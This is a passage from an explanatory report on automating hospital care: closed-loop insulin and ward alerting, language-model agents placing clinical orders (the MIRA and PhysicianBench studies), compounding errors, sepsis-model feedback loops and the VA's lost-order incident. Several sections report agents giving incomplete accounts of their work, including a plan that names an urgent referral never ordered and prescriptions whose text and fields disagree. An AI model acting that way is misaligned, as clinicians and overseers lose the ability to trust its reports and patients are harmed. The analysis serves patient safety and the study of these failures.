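Handing control back to staff is often the hardest part. The person taking over needs to know the current dose, the recent readings and what the controller has already done. Staff who rarely adjust the dose themselves may also be out of practice, and the FDA asks manufacturers to consider this risk in its guidance. Even a planned handover takes time. When a patient switches from an automated pump to injections, Olsen and colleagues advise giving long-acting insulin two hours before the pump stops. Automatic control should resume only once that insulin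 has largely worn off, about 22 hours after the last injection, because otherwise the controller would underestimate how much insulin the patient needs the next day.

### A loop for a whole ward

A ward-wide loop would connect the actions that earlier sections treated separately. The following example shows how it might work for the woman on the surgical ward. Her two o'clock readings are those given earlier, and the later readings and the hospital's rules are invented.

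1. *Measure.* At two in the morning, the nurse records her pulse, breathing and temperature.
2. *Score.* The software calculates a NEWS2 score of 4, one point below the threshold for an urgent response.
3. *Repeat the measurement.* It asks the nurse for new readings at three o'clock, without waiting until six. Her pulse has risen from 104 to 112, which brings the score to 5.
4. *Request lactate.* The software sends the order to the laboratory. At a quarter to four the result is 2.6 mmol/L, and anything above 2 counts as raised.
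5. *Call the team.* A score of 5 with a raised lactate meets the hospital's rule, so the software pages the rapid response team.
6. *Reassess.* It asks for readings every half hour and a second lactate at six. If these get worse, it pages a senior doctor. If two sets in a row are better, it returns to the normal schedule.

The team could be at the patient's bed by four o'clock. On the normal schedule, nobody would have known until six that her score had reached 5.

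The whole loop is at A3 because it follows rules the hospital wrote in advance. The team decides about fluid, antibiotics and surgery, so the loop gives no treatment. A loop that also chose these treatments would be a much bigger step.

This loop also depends on people to carry out its steps. If the nurse is too busy to take readings at three o'clock, the software has no new data. It should treat a missing reading as a reason to alert the nurse in charge, not as a sign that nothing has changed. It also needs limits, such as a maximum of two lactate tests a night without a doctor's approval. Otherwise a patient whose score stays at 5 for a harmless reason could have blood taken every hour until morning.

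### Why a ward is harder than glucose

High glucose nearly always calls for more insulin, whatever caused it. A fast pulse with a fever after a bowel operation has no single standard treatment, because different causes can produce the same readings. A patient in pain needs pain relief, one who is short of fluid needs fluid, and one with a leaking bowel needs antibiotics and probably another operation. A controller that receives only the readings can't determine which of these treatments is needed.

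Michard and Teboul (2019), in *Predictive analytics*, make the same argument about blood pressure during surgery. A machine can adjust norepinephrine well enough, but a patient whose pressure falls may need fluid, blood, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, or a lighter anaesthetic. A closed loop for norepinephrine could keep a bleeding patient's pressure steady and so hide the bleeding for a while.

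The score can also improve while the patient gets worse. Suppose software treated the woman at six o'clock to lower her score. Paracetamol might bring her temperature down to 37.8°C, and a strong painkiller might slow her breathing to 18 and her pulse to 100. Her score would fall from 5 to 1, although her bowel would still be leaking. NEWS2 has a similar flaw in how it scores oxygen, because it adds the same 2 points for a little extra oxygen as for a lot. A controller could increase the supply severalfold to keep the patient's oxygen level normal, and the score would not change.

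Results also come too slowly for this kind of control. A glucose sensor gives a reading every few minutes, but blood cultures take a day or more, and a patient may need many hours to respond to an antibiotic. A controller that kept adding treatment until the readings improved would repeat the mistake of the insulin controller that raised the dose three times before the first change showed in the readings. Waiting for a clear result avoids that mistake, but a patient with sepsis could die during the wait.

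Finally, the right target varies between patients and over time. A pulse of 100 may be acceptable two days after an operation and worrying in the same patient a week later. Even a ventilator's targets depend on the patient's condition. The Bottom Line lists INTELLiVENT-ASV's usual oxygen target as 92% to 96%, but 88% to 94% for patients with severe lung failure and 95% to 99% for those with a brain injury. A clinician therefore has to establish what is wrong with the patient before the loop can start, and on a ward at night this is often unknown.

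There seems to be no public account of a hospital that runs the whole sequence, from readings to reassessment, as one closed loop. Some steps are in use separately, such as Samsung Medical Center's automatic calls. In 2019, Michard and Teboul knew of no system, not even a prototype, that could take in enough information to decide on treatment as a clinician would when a patient's circulation is failing.

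A more recent system is still in animal testing. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* (2026) describes a closed loop that controls two drugs and fluid together, with one target for blood pressure and another for the amount of blood the heart pumps. The researchers tested it in eight anaesthetised dogs after inducing shock with an injected bacterial toxin, so the software did not have to diagnose the problem.

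## Language-model agents that prepare or place orders

An AI agent built on a language model can choose from thousands of tests, drugs and procedures, whereas a sepsis trigger can request only the tests that people have attached to it, and an insulin controller can change only the insulin. The agent reads the patient's chart, including free text such as an operation note, and selects an order. It then writes the order through the record's programming interface, which lets other programs read and change the record's data.

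Many records use a shared format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), in which an order is a form with fixed fields for details such as the patient, the requester and the code for the test.

Standing approval is harder for an agent than for a written rule because the agent decides when to order a scan, and a committee can't list all those situations in advance. The committee can only approve a set of permitted orders, such as 20 blood tests, and let the agent decide when to use them.

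### One request, step by step

Suppose the surgical ward has such an agent, and a program starts it at 2 a.m. because the woman's NEWS2 score has risen to 4.

1. *Read the chart.* The agent asks the record for her readings, operation note, drugs, allergies and recent results.
2. *Plan.* It notes that she has a fever two days after bowel surgery and that nobody has measured her lactate. It plans a lactate test and blood cultures, with a scan of the abdomen if the lactate is high.
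3. *Choose.* It finds each test in the hospital's list of valid codes.
4. *Write the orders.* It fills in a form for each test and sends it to the record.
5. *Read the result.* The lactate value comes back through the same interface.
6. *Continue.* The agent requests the scan, prescribes antibiotics, calls a surgeon or stops.

The hospital can require a doctor's confirmation after the agent makes a plan, before each order takes effect, and before the agent acts on a result. A FHIR order has a status field, and the hospital can let the agent write only "draft", so that a doctor has to change the status to "active". This arrangement is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, and it becomes A3 if the agent may write "active" itself.

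Having a doctor approve only the agent's plan is a much weaker check than having them approve the final order. A doctor might agree to "antibiotics if the lactate is high" before the agent has chosen the drug or the dose, so nobody has authorised the prescription that reaches the pharmacy. It is also safer to enforce the wait for approval through the permissions in the health record system than through the agent's instructions, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction but can't activate an order if its account lacks permission.

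### The MIRA study

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, an agent that goes through all six steps without confirmation. MIRA worked in a simulated record system on 574 past emergency cases from a Boston hospital, dating from 2008 to 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or pancreatic cancer.

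MIRA ran on GPT-4o and used a model from OpenAI's o1 series for planning. At the start of each case, it received only the patient's main symptom. A second language model played the patient and used the history in the real patient's notes to answer MIRA's questions. MIRA could also request examination findings, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit the patient. When it ordered a test that the hospital had done in the first 24 hours, the simulated record returned the real result. MIRA revised its plan as results arrived, so it worked at A4 inside the simulation.

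Ferber and colleagues write that MIRA had more than 85,000 options, but nearly all were procedures. The menu had 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 tests for microbes. The software accepted only valid test codes, so MIRA could not order a nonexistent blood test, but it could still order the wrong one.

Two groups of German doctors worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and tools as MIRA. MIRA's diagnosis was correct in 87.8% of them. Four board-certified doctors, who shared the cases between them, were correct in 78.1%, and a group of six that included four trainees was correct in 71.1%. MIRA was right and the board-certified doctor wrong in 48 cases, and the reverse was true in 18. Replacing the board-certified doctors' diagnoses with MIRA's would therefore have improved average accuracy, but about one patient in 17 would have had a correct diagnosis replaced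 with a wrong one.

MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified doctors requested 28%. For imaging, the doctors requested slightly more (62% against 55%). The Next Web's report that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors, which can inflate an accuracy score, is therefore true only of blood tests. The simulation had no ready-made panels, so a doctor had to tick each blood test separately, while an agent can list another twenty with no effort. This probably explains some of the difference in blood tests, and perhaps some of the difference in diagnosis.

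### Unsafe and guideline-breaking orders

Ferber and colleagues also checked whether the drugs that MIRA and the doctors prescribed followed clinical guidelines. Kather (2026), who led the team, reports in the study's supplement that MIRA failed 92 of 495 checks (19%) and the board-certified doctors failed 249 (50%). The table shows some of the checks.

| Treatment and condition | Patients | MIRA failed | Doctors failed |
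|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for appendicitis | 38 | 17 | 33 |
| Antibiotics for cholecystitis | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| Antibiotics for urinary tract infection | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Antibiotics for pneumonia | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Intravenous fluid for cholecystitis | 34 | 16 | 20 |
| Pain relief for pulmonary embolism | 38 | 18 | 29 |
| Anticoagulant for pulmonary embolism | 38 | 1 | 5 |

Every failure counts equally in the total, although some are much more dangerous than others. The one patient with a pulmonary embolism whose anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting) did not meet the guideline could have died, while the 18 patients without suitable pain relief would have suffered but probably survived.

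The doctors' 50% is hard to believe as a measure of real care. They failed the check on pain relief for about three-quarters of the patients with appendicitis, and few emergency departments treat patients that badly. Some probably didn't bother to prescribe routine drugs because the patients were simulated. The comparison therefore makes MIRA look better than it would in a hospital. MIRA's own failure rate, which was 21% (36 of 172) across all the antibiotic checks, is more useful for deciding how much authority to give an agent.

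That rate covers only patients whom both MIRA and the doctors had diagnosed correctly. MIRA got the diagnosis wrong in about 64 of the 574 cases, and a wrong diagnosis makes the wrong treatment more likely. A language model did the grading, though it agreed with a doctor on 94.5% of the 256 checks that both graded.

A board-certified doctor separately reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, looking for serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid prescriptions and doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, and found none. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a problem that affects one patient in 20 has about a 6% chance of not appearing among 56 patients.

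The same review found three cases of duplicated treatment. In one, MIRA correctly started two anticoagulants together for a pulmonary embolism but left out the instruction to stop one after five to seven days. If nobody on the ward had noticed, the patient would have kept taking both and been at risk of bleeding. The order looked right at the time, so a doctor who confirmed it quickly could easily have missed the omission.

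The doctor also checked each field of the 468 prescriptions for these patients. Eleven had the wrong number for the dose, eight the wrong unit and 15 the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Each type of error affected about 2% to 3% of prescriptions, and patients had about eight prescriptions each. At these rates, a hospital that admits 50 such patients a day would have about 400 prescriptions, nine or ten of them with the wrong dose number.

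The written dosing instructions were correct in all but one of the 468, so many of the faulty prescriptions had correct text but errors in the fields that a computer reads. Kather's supplement includes an example from another patient's list. The text reads "6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime", but the fields record 6 mg once a day. A nurse following the text would give 14 mg a day, while a dispensing machine following the fields would supply 6 mg, so a doctor who confirms the order needs to see both the text and the fields.

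MIRA also did more than some patients needed. It started antibiotics in four patients with a pulmonary embolism who turned out not to need them, though symptoms such as cough and fever made this defensible. For pancreatitis, only half of the procedures it requested appeared in the original record, about the same share as for the doctors. In a separate test on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed to stay, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

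### What past cases cannot show

The patient records contain only the tests that were done, so the simulation returned "N/A" when MIRA ordered any other test. Nobody can tell whether those tests would have caught a second illness or led to a needless operation. Treatment also had no effect in the simulation. MIRA could prescribe fluid, but the patient's blood pressure never responded, and the case ended at admission. The study can compare an order with a guideline or with what the hospital did, but it can't show whether the order would have helped the patient recover sooner.

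The choice of cases also made the task easier. Ferber and colleagues kept only hospital stays in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the final one. This ensured the first day's information was enough to reach the diagnosis, but it excluded patients whom the first doctors had misdiagnosed. All the patients in the main test had one of the eight conditions and needed admission. On a ward where most sepsis triggers are false, most of the patients an agent assessed for sepsis would not have it.

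The simulated patient's answers came from a history that a doctor had already organized. A real patient in pain may forget a drug or contradict herself. The team tested six variations, including an anxious patient, one who spoke only French, and one of the other sex. Across 80 cases, accuracy fell from 94% to between 84% and 92%. None of the drops was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of variations, but the largest, ten points when the patient's sex changed, would matter if it were real. Text in a record can also mislead an agent, and the team tested only the simulated patient, not MIRA, for resistance to manipulation.

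In the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee of an earlier version objected that the simulation had no delays, shortages or ambiguous data, and suggested having a clinician stand in for the record and introduce some. Another wrote that the doctors had done a task "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The team later added the board-certified doctors and the safety review, but all the doctors still worked through a simulated record without seeing patients.

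A silent trial would normally be the next step, but it works less well for an agent than for a simple trigger. A hospital can hide a sepsis score and later check whether the patient had sepsis. But an agent's second order depends on the result of its first, and in a silent trial nobody carries out the first order unless a doctor requests the same test. The hospital would therefore learn a lot about the agent's first choices but little about its later ones.

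### Tests before and after MIRA

According to Ferber and colleagues, a 2024 study of language models on real hospital cases concluded that they were not reliable enough to manage complex patients alone. In 2025, Stanford researchers introduced MedAgentBench, a test of 300 tasks in a simulated FHIR record. A typical task was to look up a patient's magnesium level and order replacement magnesium if it was low. The best model at the time completed about 70% of the tasks. The test was useful for measuring whether an agent could operate a record, but the instructions already contained most of the clinical judgement.

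Newer tests leave more to the agent. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) has 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, compared with 2,400 cases and four conditions in the test it builds on. The agent has to request each part of the history and examination separately, whereas in the older test it received the whole text at once. The test's tools are only for diagnosis, so it doesn't cover prescribing. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives the agent nine tools for reading the record and three for writing to it. The writing tools are used mainly when the agent plans a patient's discharge.

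*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports the most recent scores for test ordering, from a second version of MIRA run with newer models on 546 cases. The agent requested 44% of the recorded blood tests with Claude Sonnet 5, 39% with GPT-OSS-120B and 36% with GLM-5. The original MIRA, which used an older model, requested 51% on a slightly different set of cases.

Decision2Care, the paper's own system, requested 17% of the recorded blood tests for appendicitis and 80% for pneumonia. The Boston hospital measured about 36 blood values per patient, many of them probably because they came as part of a standard panel, so a lower percentage could reflect either good or poor judgement about which tests were needed.

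*PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on placing orders and writing up their reasoning, and it describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed at both. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little of a hormone because the signals controlling them were faulty. The agent retrieved the correct diagnosis code but concluded that she had a different form of the disease. It also wrote in its plan that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never created the order.

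Approving each order can't catch errors like the missing referral. The doctor's list of drafts contains nothing to reject, and anyone who reads the note will assume the referral is on its way. A simple program could compare every action named in the note with the orders in the record and flag any action without an order. Errors like these have more chances to build up in longer tasks.

Another approach is to estimate how likely the agent is to be right. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, have a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well each step of a diagnosis fits the relevant guideline. In its simplest form, the method turns each rating into odds and multiplies them. For ratings of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9:

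0.8/0.2 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.9/0.1 = 4 × 0.43 × 9 ≈ 15

The full method combines ratings from several guidelines and gives later steps more weight. It then uses past cases with known answers to convert the total into a probability, because odds of 15 to 1 may greatly overstate the true chance. If the result is uncertain, it consults more guidelines and checks rival diagnoses. When the agent made several attempts at each case and the method picked the best, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. The ratings distinguished right from wrong only when the model was given the guideline.

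A hospital could use such a probability to send doubtful cases to a doctor first. But Zhang, Seedat and colleagues tested the method on only three diseases, using past records. The method also checks only the diagnosis, so it would miss an order for ten times the correct dose if the diagnosis was right.

### What hospitals run now

MIRA is not used on patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia, a director at the Barcelona supercomputing centre, describes it as a research development.

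Commercial products leave the decision with a clinician. Oracle, which sells electronic records, has an agent that drafts orders for the clinician to sign (A2). Epic's tools for clinicians include summarising a chart (A0), suggesting a test (A1) and preparing an order for signature (A2). Ferber and colleagues mention a primary-care assistant from OpenAI and Penda Health that makes suggestions to clinicians during ordinary visits and is not autonomous, so it is A1.

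Administrative agents have more freedom. At MUSC Health, for example, agents complete some prior authorisations on their own. An error in a request can delay a patient's treatment, but staff can usually correct the form and resubmit it.

There seems to be no public account of a hospital where a language-model agent places clinical orders without anyone confirming them. Hospitals use A3 for fixed rules and for some prediction models, such as those that page a rapid response team, but apparently not for agents that choose the order themselves.

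Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrow, frequent tasks under a doctor's review, such as listing a patient's home medicines, putting together a set of blood tests or drafting a consultation request. Kather suggests keeping every draft pending until a doctor reviews it and clicks to approve it. That would lower the same agent from A4 in the simulation to A2 on a ward.

It would also give the doctor more to review. At MIRA's rate of about eight prescriptions per patient, a doctor who admits 12 patients in a shift would have almost 100 prescriptions to confirm, not counting tests or procedures.

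### What developers and clinicians report

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025 about agents in healthcare. The participants develop AI, introduce it into hospitals, or use it. They described nearly universal limits on autonomy, which they attributed to safety, regulation and liability. The interviews support the impression that agents rarely or never place clinical orders without confirmation.

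Participants could not agree on what "agentic" means, and some called the term a moving target. This causes trouble when a hospital buys a product, because the vendor may use the word for software that drafts a note while the buyer expects software that acts. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that if something goes wrong, developers, hospitals and regulators can each claim that someone else is responsible. A hospital could avoid much of the confusion by asking which orders the software can activate and who has to confirm them.

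The other main obstacle is how people test agents. Participants said benchmarks measure technical performance and neglect whether clinicians trust the agent to the right extent, whether it fits into their work and how it handles risk. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness, 30% considered human factors and only 5% followed the system over time.

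They also cite a test of web-browsing agents that gave zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card number. A test of prescribing would have the same flaw if it gave zero both to an agent that left a difficult dosing decision to the doctor and to one that ordered ten times the correct dose. A hospital choosing between two agents on that score could easily pick the more dangerous one.

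The interview study is a preprint with a small sample, and it covers developers' views better than those of ward staff. It lists only two participants as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. Several others had medical training but worked mainly on AI. Participants also recommended one another, which tends to bring in people with similar opinions. Nurses who would carry out an agent's orders might name different obstacles.

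## Safety risks when no clinician decides at each step

Clinicians who approve each order miss many mistakes, but each approval creates a pause in which somebody may notice that the last step went wrong. Software that carries out several steps in a row removes these pauses.

Few hospitals let AI start clinical orders, and there seems to be no public account of a patient harmed by an order that a model placed on its own. The best-documented failures come from ordering software that used no AI and from a sepsis model that only alerted staff.

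### How errors build up

In the ward loop described earlier, the nurse enters the woman's two o'clock readings and the software then takes five steps. It scores the readings, asks for new ones, orders a lactate test, pages the team and reassesses her. Suppose each step is right 98% of the time. The chance that all five are right is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

About one patient in ten is affected by at least one error, although each step fails only one time in 50. An agent that takes 20 such steps would get all of them right for about two patients in three.

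Now suppose a reviewer checks each step before the next one starts, and catches and corrects half of the errors. Each step then goes wrong 1% of the time, and the chance that all five are right is:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Even a reviewer who misses half the errors would halve the number of patients affected.

Both calculations assume that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more likely. This is often untrue on a ward. Suppose the nurse typed the readings of the man in the next bed into the woman's record. Even if the software follows its rules perfectly, her score will be wrong, her lactate test will be unnecessary, the team will go to the wrong patient, and the software will compare her later readings with a false baseline.

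The table compares two situations for 1,000 patients, with each of the five steps right 98% of the time. In the first, the steps fail for unrelated reasons. In the second, every error comes from a faulty first reading, which affects 2% of patients and makes all five steps wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | One faulty reading |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one error | 96 | 20 |
| Patients with all five steps wrong | Almost none | 20 |
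| The same, after review at every step | Almost none | 10 |

A faulty reading affects fewer patients but does more harm to each. Reviewing every step also helps less, because a reviewer who believes the reading at the first step will probably still believe it at the fifth, which is why ten patients remain in the last row. If the reviewer judged each step independently, the chance of missing all five errors would be one in 32.

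As with a faulty glucose sensor, the remedy is a separate measurement. The new readings that the loop requests at three o'clock can serve this purpose if the nurse checks the patient's name and the software waits for the readings before it orders blood. A second program that reads the same record would repeat the mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), an online guide for academic hospitals, describes a similar problem in chains of AI agents, where each agent treats the conclusion it receives from the previous one as authoritative.

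### A false alarm that leads to treatment

A chain can also go wrong when every reading is correct. Suppose the woman is only in pain. One rule orders blood cultures, and skin bacteria get into a bottle. A second rule starts antibiotics whenever a culture grows bacteria. The antibiotics give her diarrhoea, she loses fluid, and her pulse rises, which raises the score that triggered the first rule. Nobody approved the combination of rules, even though each one might look sensible to the committee that approved it.

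The number of these chains that start depends on the trigger, and one very widely used trigger performed poorly in an outside test. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan examined version 1 of Epic's AI sepsis prediction model in 38,455 hospital stays. It had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The score passed the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, only about 840 of which involved sepsis. If the model had ordered blood cultures each time, the orders would have been unnecessary in about 6,100 stays, and the model would still have missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

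Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two analyses defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later work that found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's other models were also less accurate in outside tests than in the company's own figures.

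In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits and stays in four American health systems. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14% for version 1, but 74% to 87% of the triggers were still false. The thresholds ranged from a score of 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

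A hospital can interrupt a series of automated actions by making the software stop before any action that would do more harm than the last. In the woman's case, a doctor would have to decide whether the growth in the bottle was skin bacteria before anyone gave antibiotics. Silencing a trigger for some time after it fires also helps. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Silencing stops one false alarm from producing many orders, but it can't prevent the first order.

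### Facts outside the record

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) reports a hypothetical case that a speaker named Snowdon attributed to a colleague. An algorithm recommends fluids and an antibiotic for a patient with suspected sepsis but does not account for the patient's kidney failure, which would make the treatment fatal. This error is among the easier ones to prevent, because most hospital records contain a recent kidney function test that a program can check.

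Decisions made at the bedside are harder to handle because the software can't follow them until someone records them. Suppose an 88-year-old man on the same ward agrees with his doctor at one in the morning to have no more tests and only treatment for comfort. The doctor is called away before writing it down. At two, his readings cross the threshold, and the software orders blood cultures because it finds no treatment limit in the record. The nurse who was in the room needs a quick way to pause all automatic orders for him until the doctor can confirm the limit in the record.

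Software can be wrong about what the record contains because its copy is several hours old or lacks some data. The 12 laboratory-test models in *DEPLOYR* were generally several percentage points less accurate in their silent trial than on past records, probably in part because the live system lacked some data stored in the hospital's research database.

The usual safeguard is to prevent the software from acting when an item it needs is missing or out of date, but this can exclude many patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis patients in the four health systems met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them beforehand. Staff might be reassured by the absence of an alert, so the software should report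 that it has no score and prompt a nurse to assess the patient.

### Orders that change the data

A model that uses doctors' orders as input can give a patient a high risk score because a doctor already suspects illness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on the records of 77,000 adults. Researchers measured how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly detecting the tests and treatments that doctors order once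 they suspect sepsis.

If doctors place the orders, this flaw mainly makes the model's warning late. If software places them, its own orders can raise the model's risk score. Suppose the software orders blood cultures for the woman at two o'clock. Twenty minutes later the model recalculates her risk, finds the order in her record and raises her score, although her condition hasn't changed. If a higher score starts antibiotics, she could get them because the software had ordered a test.

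To prevent this, the hospital can label every order with its source and remove the software's own orders from what the model reads. It should also check how much the model depends on treatment data. Version 2 seems to depend on this data less. Its area under the curve fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order that suggested a clinician suspected sepsis. But its inputs still include procedures and drugs given, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

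A slower version of the same problem appears when a hospital retrains a model on records that the model has influenced. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents this in 20 of those 40. The records now show that only 20 of the 100 deteriorated, so the retrained model estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital's threshold for flagging is 30%, the model no longer flags them, they no longer get prompt treatment, and 40 in every 100 deteriorate again. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success.

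They also describe the reverse, using an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients don't get it, and they die. After retraining, the model puts their chance at 0%. Every new death makes the prediction look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* works out when this can happen, and finds that a model can keep its measured accuracy after a hospital starts using it and still harm patients, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

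Hospitals can get undistorted data by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients, as an earlier example did with one trigger in 20. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises the ethical objection that once staff depend on a tool, patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. This objection is strong for a tool shown to save lives but weaker for most triggers, because nobody yet knows whether they help.

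Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead, but such trials are slow and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. Their other main suggestion is a model that predicts what would happen under a particular treatment. Building such a model requires data from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

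### Two programs and one patient

Programs can also distort each other's data. Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York used records from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate what happens when a hospital retrains a model, introduces a second model after the first, or uses two at once (HealthDay, 2023). After retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly does not flag, which means more false alarms. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the simulation also covered predictions of kidney injury and that models could impair one another's performance as well as their own.

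The researchers had to assume how staff would respond to the predictions, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real hospital. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because if a sepsis model leads to earlier treatment and fewer patients develop kidney injury, a kidney model trained on older records will overestimate the risk.

Programs that start treatment could also work against each other. Suppose one program gives fluid when a patient's blood pressure falls, and another gives a diuretic, which increases urine output, when the patient has taken in much more fluid than they have passed. The fluid triggers the diuretic, the diuretic lowers the blood pressure, and the low pressure triggers more fluid. This cycle could continue all night while both programs stay within their dose limits. A doctor prescribing both treatments would probably notice the conflict by the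 second round.

Each program should check what others have recently done to the same patient. If its next action would reverse another program's, both should stop and page a doctor. Limits should apply to each patient as well as each program, since three programs each limited to two blood tests a night could together take blood six times. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of every patient whose care a prediction has affected. A hospital could then at least identify the records distorted by predictions before it trained the next model.

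### Orders that nobody follows up

In October 2020, a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new electronic record system from Cerner, now part of Oracle. To order a scan or a follow-up visit, a doctor chose a location from a menu, but some of the locations listed could not receive that type of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system accepted the signature, showed the order as successful, and sent it to a list that staff couldn't see and didn't know about. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes what followed. The fault was in how the software routed orders, and no AI was involved.

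By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had failed to reach their intended destination. VA reviewers made 1,286 assessments and found 149 adverse events, of which two caused major harm, 52 moderate harm and 95 minor harm, a category that means no injury and no extra care. In one of the two major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless man at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. The man later phoned a crisis line with a razor in his hand and had to be hospitalized.

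VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report. He attributed unfulfilled orders mainly to human error and argued that radiology orders, 77% of the total, should not be counted. Some radiology staff could find those orders in a separate list, so 11,000 is not the number of patients who went without care. But the VA Office of Inspector General pointed out that VA's old record system warned doctors about invalid orders and would not let them sign them. Doctors will always make occasional mistakes when choosing from a menu, but those mistakes led to lost orders only in the new system.

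The repairs took a long time. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022 a VA official told the inspectors that the list held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had counted 522 that morning. In another inspection of the same centre, the VA Office of Inspector General found that the ordering software had mistakenly stopped some patients' medications.

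The hospital discovered the missing orders within four days because patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled and a radiology technician reported the problem. When an order is automatic, there may be nobody who knows to ask about it. If the woman's lactate request disappeared at two in the morning, neither she nor the doctor would know. The nurse might see "lactate requested" on the screen and assume that the laboratory was dealing with it.

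Software that starts an order should therefore keep it open until a result comes back. For example, it could alert the woman's nurse if the laboratory has not confirmed the request within 15 minutes, and the nurse in charge if there is no result within an hour. A separate program should run these checks, because a fault that loses orders may also lose the reminders. It is safer still if the record rejects an order it can't deliver, as the VA's old record did.

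### The harm from waiting

A pause for approval has its own risks. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In the four health systems that tested version 2 of Epic's model, between 7% and 12% of sepsis patients died in hospital. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 sepsis patients die with prompt treatment, and that the 4% is a relative increase. If all 1,000 wait three hours longer, the number of deaths is:

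100 × 1.04³ ≈ 112.5

Software that treated these 1,000 patients immediately would prevent 12.5 deaths. If its trigger is right a third of the time, it would also treat 2,000 patients who don't have sepsis, or 160 for each death prevented. Many doctors would accept 160 needless first doses of an antibiotic to save a life, so this is a serious argument for letting software start treatment.

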